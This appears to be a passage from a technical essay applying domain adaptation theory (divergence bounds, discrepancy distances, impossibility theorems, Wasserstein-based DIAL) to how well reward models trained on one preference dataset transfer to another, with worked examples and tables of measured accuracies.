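Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a developer freezes Llama-3.1-8B and trains only a final linear layer on the 4,096 numbers it uses to represent a text. Then v is 4,096. With 40,000 pairs from each dataset, about the size of HelpSteer3, the extra term is about 6, although an error can never exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million pairs from each dataset, and training the rest of the network too would make H even larger. Ben-David and colleagues likewise considered their few thousand product reviews far too few to get meaningful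 numbers from a related bound. We can still ask how good the bound would be without sampling error, if we knew d and λ exactly.

### An example with two rules

Suppose H contains only two rules, "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the correct response". Every pair has one correct response, and the two responses always differ in length. The rules disagree on 10% of source pairs and 50% of target pairs. Half the divergence is therefore 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

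If the annotators of both datasets prefer the correct response, the correctness rule makes no errors on either dataset, so λ is 0. The length rule has a source error of 0.1, so its bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5, which equals its true target error. The correctness rule has a source error of 0 and a bound of 0.4, but its true target error is 0.

If the target annotators instead prefer the longer response and the texts are unchanged, the divergence stays the same because it doesn't involve labels. The correctness rule now has errors of 0 on the source and 0.5 on the target, and the length rule has 0.1 and 0, so the length rule has the lower sum and λ is 0.1.

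| Target annotators prefer | Rule | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Length | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct response | Correctness | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Longer response | Length | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Longer response | Correctness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer who trains on the source will get the correctness rule, because it has no source error. The rule's target error is 0 or 0.5, depending on the target annotators, but the bound on that error only rises from 0.4 to 0.5. When the error is 0, the bound is loose because ½d has to cover every model in the class, including a length rule that the developer would never choose.

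A larger class doesn't lower the bound. A third rule could prefer the correct response when a pair looks like the source and the longer response when it looks like the target. When the target annotators prefer length, this rule is right about every pair, so adding it to the class lowers λ from 0.1 to 0. But it agrees with the correctness rule on every source pair and disagrees with it on half of the target pairs, so ½d rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The correctness rule's bound is still 0.5, because the change in the annotators' taste is now counted in the divergence instead of λ.

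Large language models can probably represent many rules of this third kind. Responses are so much longer in HelpSteer3 than in Anthropic's helpful pairs that length alone would often identify which dataset a pair comes from. Consider a reward model r, and another that gives the same scores as r on HelpSteer3-like text and the opposite scores on Anthropic-like text. The two models agree on every HelpSteer3 pair and disagree on every Anthropic pair. If H contains both, ½d is 1 and the bound is vacuous for every model in H. The bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of H, and for a fully fine-tuned network, a realistic H may well make it vacuous.

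### The discrepancy distance

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) generalised the divergence to other ways of counting errors. Let L(a, b) be the loss from predicting a when the answer is b. The discrepancy distance is the largest difference, over all h and h′ in H, between the average of L(h(z), h′(z)) on the source and its average on the target. If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, this distance equals ½d (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*).

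The generalisation is useful for reward models because their scores contain more information than their choices. L could be the absolute difference between two predicted preference probabilities. But the main theorem requires L to be symmetric and to obey the triangle inequality, and the logarithmic loss that developers minimise in training doesn't meet these conditions. The discrepancy also has a tighter estimation term because it uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the actual sample, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst possible sample.

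Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the bound itself. Let h_S\* be the model in H with the lowest source error and h_T\* the one with the lowest target error. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T\*) + ε_S(h, h_S\*) + disc + ε_S(h_S\*, h_T\*)

The proof is much like the earlier one. The target error of h is at most the target error of h_T\* plus the rate at which h and h_T\* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most disc. On the source, h can disagree with h_T\* only where h disagrees with h_S\* or h_S\* disagrees with h_T\*.

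Subtracting ε_T(h_T\*) from both sides limits how much h's target error can exceed that of the best possible target model, h_T\*. A model that a developer trains on the target can't have a lower error than h_T\*, so the same limit applies to the target gap. This bound therefore suits the target gap, whereas Ben-David and colleagues' bound suits the accuracy drop.

The rearranged bound is also much tighter when labels are noisy. In the example with two rules, if annotators in both datasets prefer the correct response but flip 20% of all labels at random, the correctness rule has an error of 0.2 on each dataset. λ is then 0.4, and Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1. In Mansour and colleagues' version, the correctness rule is both h_S\* and h_T\*, so two of the terms are zero and the bound is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The rule's true target error is 0.2. The older bound is looser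 because it includes the noise three times, once in the source error and twice in λ, while the newer one includes it once.

This matters a lot for preference data. If the source and target had the same distribution and the best model had an error of 25%, the older bound would cap that model's error at 75%, which is worse than guessing, while the newer one would give the correct 25%. Mansour and colleagues note that neither bound is always smaller, but they find theirs more favourable in several plausible cases.

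They give a stronger guarantee for regularised kernel methods, a family of simpler models that includes support vector machines. If source and target share a labelling rule that belongs to H, then on every example the loss of the source-trained model differs from that of the target-trained model by at most a constant times √(disc / β), where β is the strength of the regularisation. This directly answers the question behind the target gap, but labelling shift violates the assumption that source and target share a labelling rule.

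### Divergences for a particular model

Both bounds take a maximum over all pairs of models in H, although the developer cares about only one model. In line 2 of the derivation, one of the two models is h, which the developer has already trained. We can therefore keep h fixed and replace ½d with

D(h) = the maximum, over all h′ in H, of ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

This is never larger than ½d, and the bound becomes ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D(h) + λ.

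A class with three rules shows how much this can help. One rule ranks the correct response higher, one the longer response and one the more formal response. In the source, the incorrect response is both longer and more formal in 30% of pairs and neither in the rest, so the length and formality rules always agree. In the target, the incorrect response is longer in 30% of pairs and more formal in a different 30%, so these two rules disagree on 60% of pairs and ½d is 0.6. But the correctness rule disagrees with each of the others on 30% of pairs in both datasets, so its D is 0. If annotators prefer correct responses, its bound falls from 0.6 to 0, which equals its true target error. The length rule's D is still 0.6, so its bound stays at 0.9, although its true target error is 0.3.

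D(h) also drops the absolute value, so it can differ between the two directions of transfer. In the reverse of the two-rule example, length and correctness disagree on 50% of source pairs and only 10% of target pairs, and all annotators prefer correct responses. Half the divergence is still 0.4, but D is 0 for both rules because they disagree no more often on the target than on the source. The bound that uses D therefore correctly gives the correctness rule a target error of 0. Training pairs on which plausible rules disagree offer a better guarantee than pairs on which they agree, and the original bound does not reflect this.

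Zhang and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to the margin disparity discrepancy. It replaces the yes-or-no count of disagreements with a graded one, in which a narrow agreement counts partly as a disagreement. For a reward model, the natural margin would be the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair.

Another version, the source-guided discrepancy, keeps h_S\* fixed instead of h. Redko and colleagues credit it to Kuroki and colleagues (2019). They report that it is much easier to estimate than the original discrepancy and never gives a looser bound. In the three-rule example, the source-guided discrepancy is 0 because the correctness rule is h_S\*. The rearranged bound on the length rule's error is then 0.3, which equals its true error.

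Localised discrepancies restrict the maximum to part of H, so that absurd models don't inflate it, but using them requires knowing which part to keep. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that in standard domain adaptation, where the target has no labels, nobody can estimate such local quantities, which limits their use in algorithms. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, instead let the weights on the training examples change with the model under consideration. They prove more favourable bounds than for the original discrepancy, mainly for models that predict a number rather than a class. Other bounds use density ratios or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

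These refinements shrink the part of the bound that depends on the text. According to a survey by Redko and colleagues, most of the bounds it covers, including those of Mansour, Kuroki and Zhang, still contain a term that nobody can estimate from source labels and unlabelled text.

### Why λ needs target labels

In the two-rule example, the target texts were identical in both cases and only the annotators' preferences changed. That change raised λ from 0 to 0.1 and the correctness rule's error from 0 to 0.5. The source labels and the unlabelled target pairs would be the same in both cases, even with an unlimited supply of pairs, so no calculation on those data could give the right λ for each.

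PKU-SafeRLHF is a real case of this kind because it labels each pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the helpfulness labels as the source and the harmlessness labels as the target, the divergence is 0. If the labels conflict on 40% of pairs, any model must be wrong about one of the two labels on each of those pairs, so λ is at least 0.4. It is exactly 0.4 if H contains a model that predicts one set of labels perfectly. The bound for a perfect helpfulness model is then 0 + 0 + 0.4, which equals its true target error, but only because we used the target labels to calculate λ.

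Estimating λ means estimating the target error of h\*, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to do that accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source model. For a reward model, a few hundred labelled target pairs are enough to measure the trained model's accuracy directly, which makes the bound unnecessary. Finding h\* and its error would take far more pairs.

In their experiments, they assumed that λ was negligible. The task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with different products as source and target. A single good rule probably exists for all products, since "waste of my time" is negative whether the review is of a book or a deep fryer. Preferences between responses are a much harder case because annotators disagree with one another and sometimes follow different instructions.

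The measured accuracies give a rough estimate of λ for real preference datasets. λ can't exceed the sum of any one model's errors on the two datasets. The Llama model trained on Anthropic's helpful pairs has errors of 27.4% on those pairs and 32.2% on HelpSteer3, so λ is at most about 60%. The models trained on each dataset reach accuracies of 72.6% on Anthropic's pairs and 79.3% on HelpSteer3. If no model in the class could beat those accuracies, λ would be at least 48%. Under that assumption, the bound on the HelpSteer3 model's error on Anthropic's pairs is at least 20.7% + 48%, or about 69%, before adding the divergence. Its true error is 39%, and guessing would give 50%. λ may be lower because a better model could exist in the class, but it would have to be far lower for the bound to be useful.

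An exact formula wouldn't remove the need for target labels either. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, replaced the inequality with an equation for the best source predictor that uses a given representation of the data. Loss is measured by cross-entropy, the kind of loss that reward models minimise in training. The predictor's target loss equals its source loss, plus the effect of the labels changing for the same representation, plus the effect of the mix of representations changing. Computing the first effect requires target labels.

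They illustrate this with an example from earlier work, which translates easily to preferences. The correct response is always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target, and annotators always prefer the correct response. The rules "prefer the correct" and "prefer the shorter" both have a source error of 0, but on the target the first has an error of 0 and the second an error of 1. Source labels and unlabelled target text don't show which rule the target annotators follow. Even a developer who knew that λ is 0 here could end up with the wrong model.

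### What the impossibility theorems prove

A training procedure that uses unlabelled target pairs as well as labelled source pairs might not need all of these conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* considers every such procedure and three assumptions that might make it succeed: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and an unchanged labelling rule, as in input shift.

The bound implies that if the divergence and λ are both small, a procedure that minimises source error will come close to the best target error in the class, given enough data. The theorems show that an unchanged labelling rule can't replace either condition. For any procedure and any number of examples, there are source and target distributions that satisfy the unchanged-rule assumption and one of the other two conditions, but on which the procedure has at least a 50% chance of returning a model with a target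 error of at least 50%.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that a small divergence isn't enough, using an example in which source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point 1. The models in the class are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and every interval contains nearly the same share of each dataset because the points alternate, so the divergence is tiny. No point belongs to both datasets, so a single labelling rule fits them both, as the assumption requires. But the best source model predicts 0 nearly everywhere and gets almost every target point wrong, and λ is close to 1.

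If two preference datasets have no pair in common, one rule can always account for both sets of labels, however much the annotators' tastes differ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make a similar point about two samples from a large domain, which are unlikely to share an example. So we can't test whether the rule is unchanged and only the inputs have shifted without a further assumption, such as that similar pairs get similar labels. The double labelling of PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this problem.

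The theorem about λ has a similar proof. Suppose that 1% of source pairs and all target pairs concern medicine, with no pair in common. The target annotators may prefer longer answers or shorter ones. In either case, some model can agree with the target annotators on medicine and with the source labels on everything else. Its source error is at most 1%, so λ is at most 0.01. The divergence is close to its maximum, since two models can differ on medicine alone. Whatever model a procedure returns, each of its answers on a target pair is right in one of these two cases and wrong in the other. Its target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and there is no way to tell from the available data which case is real.

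Even under stronger assumptions, adaptation can require a very large number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the source and target are closely related and that a small class of models contains one that is perfect on the target. The total number of examples a procedure needs still grows without limit as the number of possible examples grows, and the number of possible pairs of written responses is enormous. In some settings, though, most of the examples can be unlabelled target pairs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

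All these results concern the worst case. For each training procedure, the proofs use target labels chosen to make it fail, but real annotators don't choose their preferences that way. The Llama model trained on RAIL did very well on PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs, although no theorem guaranteed this. The theorems don't settle whether divergence, which guarantees nothing by itself, is still small for dataset pairs that transfer well and large for those that don't.

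## Does the distance between two datasets predict how well a reward model transfers?

Distances between datasets have predicted accuracy losses moderately well in some text-classification tasks and hardly at all in others. For the Llama reward models that Le and colleagues tested, a distance that is the same in both directions can account for at most 43% of the variation in target gaps and 8% of the variation in accuracy drops.

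### Estimating a distance with a classifier

Computing the HΔH-divergence exactly would mean searching every pair of models in the class. The usual shortcut is the proxy A-distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, take equally many unlabelled examples from the two datasets and train a classifier to tell which dataset each example came from. They then convert the classifier's error rate, e, into a distance:

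proxy A-distance = 2 × (1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, and an error of 0% gives the maximum, 2. Calculating the distance doesn't require preference labels.

The result may be too low to use safely in the bound. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues point out that the trained classifier may not be the best one in its class, and that even the best one gives only a lower limit on the HΔH-divergence. A guarantee needs an upper limit, which is computationally intractable to find even for linear classifiers.

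The two responses in a preference pair come in random order, so every reward model prefers response A in half the pairs of any dataset. The distance would therefore always be zero if we used reward models to tell the datasets apart. The bound depends on how often two reward models disagree, so we have to convert a dataset classifier into two reward models.

Any reward model can be paired with a copy whose scores are reversed whenever the classifier assigns the prompt to the target. If the classifier reads only the prompt and is wrong about 5% of the prompts from each dataset, the two models disagree on 5% of source pairs and 95% of target pairs. ½d is therefore at least 0.9 if the hypothesis class contains both models. For a classifier with error rate e, ½d is at least 1 − 2e. Once the classifier gets 75% of prompts right, ½d alone is at least 0.5 and the bound is vacuous.

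### Why the distance saturates

A classifier can often tell two datasets apart easily. Ben-David and colleagues measured a distance of 1.796 between Wall Street Journal articles and biomedical abstracts, using about three million features of the words and their contexts. That distance corresponds to a classifier error of about 5%. Because the maximum distance is 2, values this high differ little between a fairly different dataset and a completely different one. Classifiers with errors of 2% and 0.1% give distances of 1.92 and 1.996, although a model might transfer well in one case and badly in the other.

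A smaller distance isn't always a good sign either. Replacing the features with 200 random combinations of them reduced the distance to 0.223. But a program trained on the newspaper text to label each word's part of speech then had an error of 56.1% on the biomedical text, up from 25.3%. The random combinations had removed information needed for the labeling as well as information that identified the source.

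Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, deliberately saturated the proxy A-distance by adding a tag to the start of every product review to mark it as source or target. The tag has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it let a classifier separate the datasets perfectly, so the distance was at its maximum for every pair of datasets. The distance then predicted accuracy losses no better than assuming the average loss every time.

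They also tried a version of the distance that uses the final layer of the network trained to classify the reviews, which could in principle learn to ignore the tag. This version did slightly worse than the average-loss prediction overall, although the tag affected it less when the network was deeper.

Preference datasets contain many natural tags of this kind. HelpSteer3's prompts are much longer than those in Anthropic's helpful data, and PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts average 61 tokens, compared with 149 in Anthropic's harmless data. A classifier could probably tell which dataset most of these prompts come from by their length and format, which may have little to do with how hard it is to judge the responses. RAIL might be an exception, since its prompts average 137 tokens and may derive from Anthropic's.

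### Tests on text classifiers

Early tests used tasks in which the labelling rule stays nearly the same. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothing, using the dataset from *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* by Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007). Classifiers trained on reviews further from the clothing reviews had higher error, as the theory suggests. However, the size of the bound was uninformative, because the distance alone was well above 0.5 for books and DVDs.

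The distance was still useful for deciding how much weight to give each dataset when training on a large source sample and a small labelled target sample. Ben-David and colleagues chose the weight that minimised an approximate version of their bound, and it gave low error in every case they plotted. A bound can therefore greatly overestimate the error and still help in choosing what to train on. For values close to those in their experiments, the theory implies that training should use only target data once there are 3,130 labelled target reviews.

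Elsahar and Gallé tried to predict the size of the accuracy drop. They used reviews from 23 domains (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and the film site IMDb), which gave 506 pairs of source and target. For each source model, they measured the drop on several labelled datasets and fitted a straight line relating the drop to the distance between source and target. They then used the line to predict the drop on a new dataset from its distance alone.

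Predictions based on the proxy A-distance were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 points for always predicting the mean drop. The version based on the trained network's final layer reduced the average error to 2.15 points and the largest error from 8.2 points to 4.6. Drops were much smaller in a second task, labelling parts of speech, and there the ordinary proxy A-distance had a larger average error than always predicting the mean drop (1.24 points against 1.06).

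An average error of 2.5 points is good, but for a reward model with accuracy near 70%, measuring accuracy on only about 200 randomly chosen labelled target pairs gives a similar average error. The regression method also needs labels, because fitting the line requires measured accuracy drops on other datasets. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled datasets were enough for acceptable predictions. Le and colleagues tested each reward model on only two datasets besides its own, which is too few to fit such a line.

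In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 distances on 130 combinations of source and target. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names in text and classifying sentiment. The proxy A-distance correlated with the accuracy drop at 0.48, 0.43 and 0.54, respectively. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the distance accounts for 18% to 29% of the variation in the drop.

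No distance was best for every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often common words appear in the two datasets, had a correlation of 0.71 with the drop in performance for sentiment but only 0.41 for part-of-speech tagging. Cosine distance, based on the angle between two sets of features, had almost no correlation with the drop in two of the three tasks. Distances based on word counts did about as well as those based on a neural network's representations, and someone who picked a distance without testing it could easily have picked one that didn't predict the drop.

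Kashyap and colleagues also questioned whether a dataset is the right unit of comparison. When they looked for clusters in the text, the datasets mostly overlapped, and many examples fitted a neighbouring dataset as well as their own. Preference data probably has the same problem, since a single distance from HelpSteer3 to another dataset averages over code, science and general conversation. In the experiments on RewardBench 2, the better training collection for factual questions was the worse one for staying on topic, a difference that a single distance can't capture.

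### Distance predicts the target gap better than the drop

These studies measured only the accuracy drop. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) also measured the target gap, which they call the "target drop". They studied seven language tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 combinations of model, source and target. The table shows how strongly three things correlate in their fine-tuned models. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the home difference is the source model's score on its own dataset minus the target-trained model's score on the target.

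| Task | Average loss (points) | Distance and drop | Distance and target gap | Home difference and drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Answering questions | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Writing questions | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
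| Summarising | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Writing titles | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Distance correlates more strongly with the target gap than with the drop in six of the seven tasks, though only slightly in some. For question answering, it correlates with neither. The drop also includes the home difference, and two datasets can use similar words but differ greatly in difficulty or label noise. Distance is almost no help in predicting the drop for five of the seven tasks. It predicts the drop better for the sentiment tasks, which dominated earlier research.

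Correlations between distance and accuracy loss were highest where models lost the most accuracy. Calderon and colleagues also tested large language models that saw a few source examples in the prompt, without further training. These models lost less accuracy than fine-tuned models when the examples came from another dataset, and their losses had no correlation with distance above 0.26. Reward models are fine-tuned, and their average target gap of 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets is fairly large compared with the gaps in the table. This gives some reason to expect a useful correlation between distance and the target gap for reward models.

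For reward models too, most of the variation in the drop comes from the home difference, which has nothing to do with transfer and can't be calculated without labels from the target. The drop and the home difference correlate at 0.91 across the twelve Llama transfers that Le and colleagues measured, partly because the drop is by definition the sum of the home difference and the target gap.

Results from computer vision are also discouraging. *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found that two common distances, the Fréchet distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, didn't give reliable estimates of accuracy on new data. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of two sets of features. The maximum mean discrepancy is based on the smooth function whose average differs most between the datasets.

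### Testing the bound on reward models

Le and colleagues report simple differences between their datasets, such as average length, but no divergence. Their accuracies can still be used to test the bound. Under its two-sided version, any model's error rates on two datasets can differ by at most ½d + λ, so ½d + λ must be at least as large as any difference observed. Because ½d + λ is the same for every model in the class, the bound must allow every other model a difference at least that large.

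For PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's harmless pairs, that minimum is 24.4 points, the loss for the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The model trained on Anthropic's harmless pairs has a source error of 27.5%, so the bound on its PKU-SafeRLHF error is at least 27.5% + 24.4%, or 51.9%, which is worse than guessing. Its measured error on PKU-SafeRLHF is 7.4%.

The table repeats this calculation for all six pairs of datasets. In each row, the larger of the two models' accuracy drops gives the minimum for ½d + λ, and the bound applies to the other model.

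| Transfer under test | Minimum ½d + λ | Source error | Lowest possible bound | Measured target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 24.4 | 27.5% | 51.9% | 7.4% |
| Anthropic harmless → RAIL | 20.8 | 27.5% | 48.3% | 9.8% |
| Anthropic helpful → HelpSteer3 | 18.4 | 27.4% | 45.7% | 32.2% |
| Anthropic helpful → UltraFeedback | 12.6 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.1 | 8.9% | 17.0% | 3.5% |
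| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 6.1 | 20.7% | 26.7% | 26.5% |

The bound holds in every row, as it must, but in the first two it would allow a model that is right more than 90% of the time on one dataset to do about as badly as guessing on the other. The bound exceeds the measured error by at least the difference between the drops in the two directions, which is 13.5 points (18.4 − 4.9) for Anthropic's helpful pairs and HelpSteer3.

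The bound may be inaccurate for HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback despite the close match in the last row. The 6.1 points are only a minimum derived from the target labels, and the true value of ½d + λ is probably much higher. The models trained on these two datasets have home errors of 20.7% and 22.7%. If no model in the class could do better on either dataset, λ would be at least 43%, and the bound would be at least 64% before adding any divergence. Replacing ½d with the model-specific D(h) wouldn't lower this minimum, because D(h) is never negative.

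Sampling error doesn't change the result much. The 24.4-point difference comes from test sets of 1,222 and 2,298 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The bound of 51.9% adds another measured error, which raises the standard error to about 2 points. The true minimum could therefore be slightly below 50%, but it couldn't plausibly be near the measured error of 7.4%, which has a standard error of 0.7 points. HelpSteer3's test set has only 915 pairs, so the standard errors are about 2 points for the lowest possible bound of 45.7% and 1.5 points for the measured error of 32.2%.

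Each comparison assumes that both models belong to the same hypothesis class, which is reasonable here because Le and colleagues used the same pretrained model and training settings for every dataset.

### Transfer in opposite directions

A symmetric distance gives the same prediction for both directions of transfer. This works for HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's helpful pairs, where the target gaps are 11.7 and 11.6 points. It fails for PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, where the gap is 9.9 points from PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL and −7.2 points in the other direction, a difference of 17.1 points with a standard error of about 2.

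The table shows how much of the variation the best possible symmetric distance would explain. This distance would assign each pair of datasets the average of the losses in the two directions, which is the single number that best fits the results. The average is the same for drops and gaps because the home differences cancel.

| Results to predict | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Target gaps, all twelve transfers | 43% | 42% |
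| Target gaps, helpfulness datasets only | 76% | 72% |
| Target gaps, harmlessness datasets only | under 1% | 3% |
| Accuracy drops, all twelve transfers | 8% | 9% |

These are ceilings, because the numbers were chosen with the results already known. A distance calculated from text would do worse. The ceiling for the drop also applies to the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, because subtracting the source error from that bound leaves ½d + λ, which is the same in both directions.

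Distance could help predict transfer between the helpfulness datasets, but it can add almost nothing for the harmlessness datasets. For each of the other two harmlessness datasets, training on PKU-SafeRLHF gives worse transfer than training on the remaining one. Reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF also do poorly on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so its distance from the others is probably not the main problem. If the cause is noise in its training labels, correcting them might improve transfer a lot without changing any distance calculated from the text.

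Some distances depend on direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is large when the first dataset contains many words that are rare in the second, and it can be small in the other direction. Such a measure could fit the harmlessness results better. Kashyap and colleagues included it in their comparison, and it did no better than the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence in two tasks and barely better in the third. Mansour and colleagues' rearranged bound also depends on direction, because it measures how often the best source model and the best target model disagree on the source data. But finding the best target model requires target labels.

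A symmetric distance can predict only the average target gap across the two directions of transfer, so a fair test would compare it with that average. The lengths that Le and colleagues report allow a very crude version of this test, with the ratio between two datasets' average preferred-response lengths as the distance.

| Datasets | Length ratio | Average gap, Llama | Average gap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
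| Anthropic helpful and HelpSteer3 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| Anthropic helpful and UltraFeedback | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback | 1.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic harmless and RAIL | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The two datasets that differ most in length also have the largest average gap for both model families. The rank correlation over all six pairs is 0.71 for Llama but only 0.31 for Qwen. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.71 or higher would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The helpfulness datasets also generally have larger gaps, so part of the correlation may reflect the kind of preference rather than length. HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback have similar lengths but an average gap of 6 to 7.5 points, perhaps because human annotators judged HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback.

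## Does making source and target look alike to the model improve transfer?

In several experiments, training a reward model to give source and target responses similar representations raised its accuracy on the target. In most of these experiments, the same rule decided preferences in both datasets. When the rule differs, this training can have no effect or make the model worse.

The idea follows from the bounds. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its features, and a difference between two datasets can affect the model's choices only if it survives in the features. If an English answer and its Korean translation have the same features, the model has to score them equally. A developer can't change the distance between two collections of text, but can train the features to bring them closer together. (Representation anchoring, which Le and colleagues tested, instead keeps the features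 close to those of the pretrained model and uses no target text.)

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method for making source and target look alike to a reward model. DIAL needs labelled preference pairs from the source but only unlabelled responses from the target.

### The Wasserstein distance

DIAL measures how far apart the source and target features are with the Wasserstein distance, W₁. This is the smallest average distance that the source points could travel to coincide with the target points. If source responses sit at 0 and 1 on a line and target responses sit at 0.05 and 1.05, each point moves by 0.05, so W₁ is 0.05. If the target responses sat at 10 and 11, W₁ would be 10. A flexible enough classifier could separate source from target perfectly in both cases, so the proxy A-distance would be 2 for both.

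There is an equivalent definition that a neural network can approximate:

W₁ = the maximum, over all functions f with slope at most 1, of (average of f on one dataset) − (average of f on the other)

In the first example, f(x) = x has an average of 0.55 on the target and 0.5 on the source, which again gives 0.05.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, developed the training method that DIAL adapts. They point out that when a classifier separates two datasets perfectly, it provides almost no signal about how to change the features, but the Wasserstein distance still provides one. On twelve transfers between types of Amazon review, their method raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 82.4%. A similar method that used a classifier instead reached 80.7%.

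### How DIAL trains a reward model

Wu and Choudhury start from Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, and remove its final layer. What remains turns a prompt and response into 2,048 features. They add two parts that each return a single number: a reward head, which gives the response its score, and a critic, which estimates the Wasserstein distance. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The critic adjusts to give source responses higher numbers than target responses on average. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1, so the difference between the two averages approximates W₁.
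2. The critic stays fixed while the language model changes its features to make that difference smaller.
3. The reward head and the language model learn from the labelled source pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

This is adversarial training, because the first two steps push the same number in opposite directions.

Neither of those steps uses preference labels. The critic compares all the source responses with all the target responses, so the distance would be just as small if training matched good Korean answers with bad English ones and bad Korean answers with good English ones. The pretrained model probably prevents this, because its features may already place similar answers in different languages near one another. When Wu and Choudhury plotted the features for Korean legal questions, preferred Korean answers ended up near preferred English ones. Without the critic, preferred and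 rejected Korean answers stayed mixed together.

### A gap in the theorem

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a theorem. They define the error of a reward model r as the average of σ(r(losing response) − r(winning response)), a smooth version of the share of pairs it gets wrong. The theorem is

target error ≤ source error + 2 · K · ¼ · W₁

where K is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance, and ¼ is the steepest slope of σ. There is no λ or any other term for differences in how people label the two datasets. If the theorem were true, unlabelled text would be enough to guarantee good transfer.

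The proof replaces the winner and the loser with two unlabeled responses, y and y′, and studies the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)). It shows that this average changes little between datasets that are close together, but without labels the average is not the error. If the two responses come in random order, the average is exactly 0.5 for every reward model on every dataset, because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1.

The example with responses on a line shows the problem. Suppose the source annotators prefer the response at 1 to the one at 0, and the target annotators prefer the response at 0.05 to the one at 1.05. The reward at position x is 4x, so K is 4.

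- The source error is σ(0 − 4), or about 0.02.
- The bound on the target error is 0.02 + 2 · 4 · ¼ · 0.05, or about 0.12.
- The true target error is σ(4.2 − 0.2), or about 0.98.

The model orders every source pair correctly and every target pair wrongly. The same problem arises with real data in PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the same texts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the texts are identical, W₁ is 0, and the theorem would guarantee that a model's error on the harmlessness labels is no higher than its error on the helpfulness labels.

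One way to repair the theorem is to restore λ, as in the bound that Shen, Qu and colleagues proved. In the example, no reward with a slope of at most 4 can fit both datasets, so λ is at least 0.9, which raises the bound above 1. The other way is to assume that both datasets share a labelling rule under which a small change in the responses changes the probability of a preference only slightly. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the term for labelling differences disappears from a Wasserstein bound under this kind of assumption. The rule's steepness then has to be added to the reward model's.

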